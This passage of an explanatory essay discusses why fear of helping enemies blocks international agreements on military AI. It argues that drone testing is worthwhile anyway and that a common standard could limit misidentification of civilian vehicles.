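At the summit in Spain, the Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", BTW Media reported. Each country might prefer a world in which everyone follows the rules, but each fears losing if it follows them and its enemy doesn't. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) identifies the same fear as the main obstacle to agreement.

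States are right to fear that some limits would help an enemy that ignored them. If one army disarms its drones after 30 minutes and the other lets them search for targets for six hours, the second will probably destroy more tanks. Delay is also harmful, especially for a country already under attack. A rule requiring six months of trials before each software update would help whichever side ignored it.

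It is much less convincing as an argument against testing itself, which is worthwhile even if the enemy signs no agreement. Skipping winter trials doesn't make a drone work any better in winter. Suppose an army expects its drones to recognise 60% of tanks and discovers in the first snow that they recognise 30%, the figures Bloomberg published for Maven's models. It will need about twice as many drones to find the same number of tanks. It may also hit its own vehicles, a serious risk in Ukraine, where both armies drive tanks of the same Soviet designs.

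Self-interest gives an army a strong reason to measure how often its weapon would miss tanks or attack its own side, but a weaker reason to measure how often it would hit a bus in enemy territory. An army could deliberately lower the cut-off for identifying a target to destroy more tanks, even though the weapon would also hit more of the other country's civilians by mistake. A common standard would therefore add most to what armies already have reason to do by limiting false alarms for civilian vehicles. States could also negotiate these limits, and check them in observed trials, while revealing fewer military secrets than they would for other parts of a standard.
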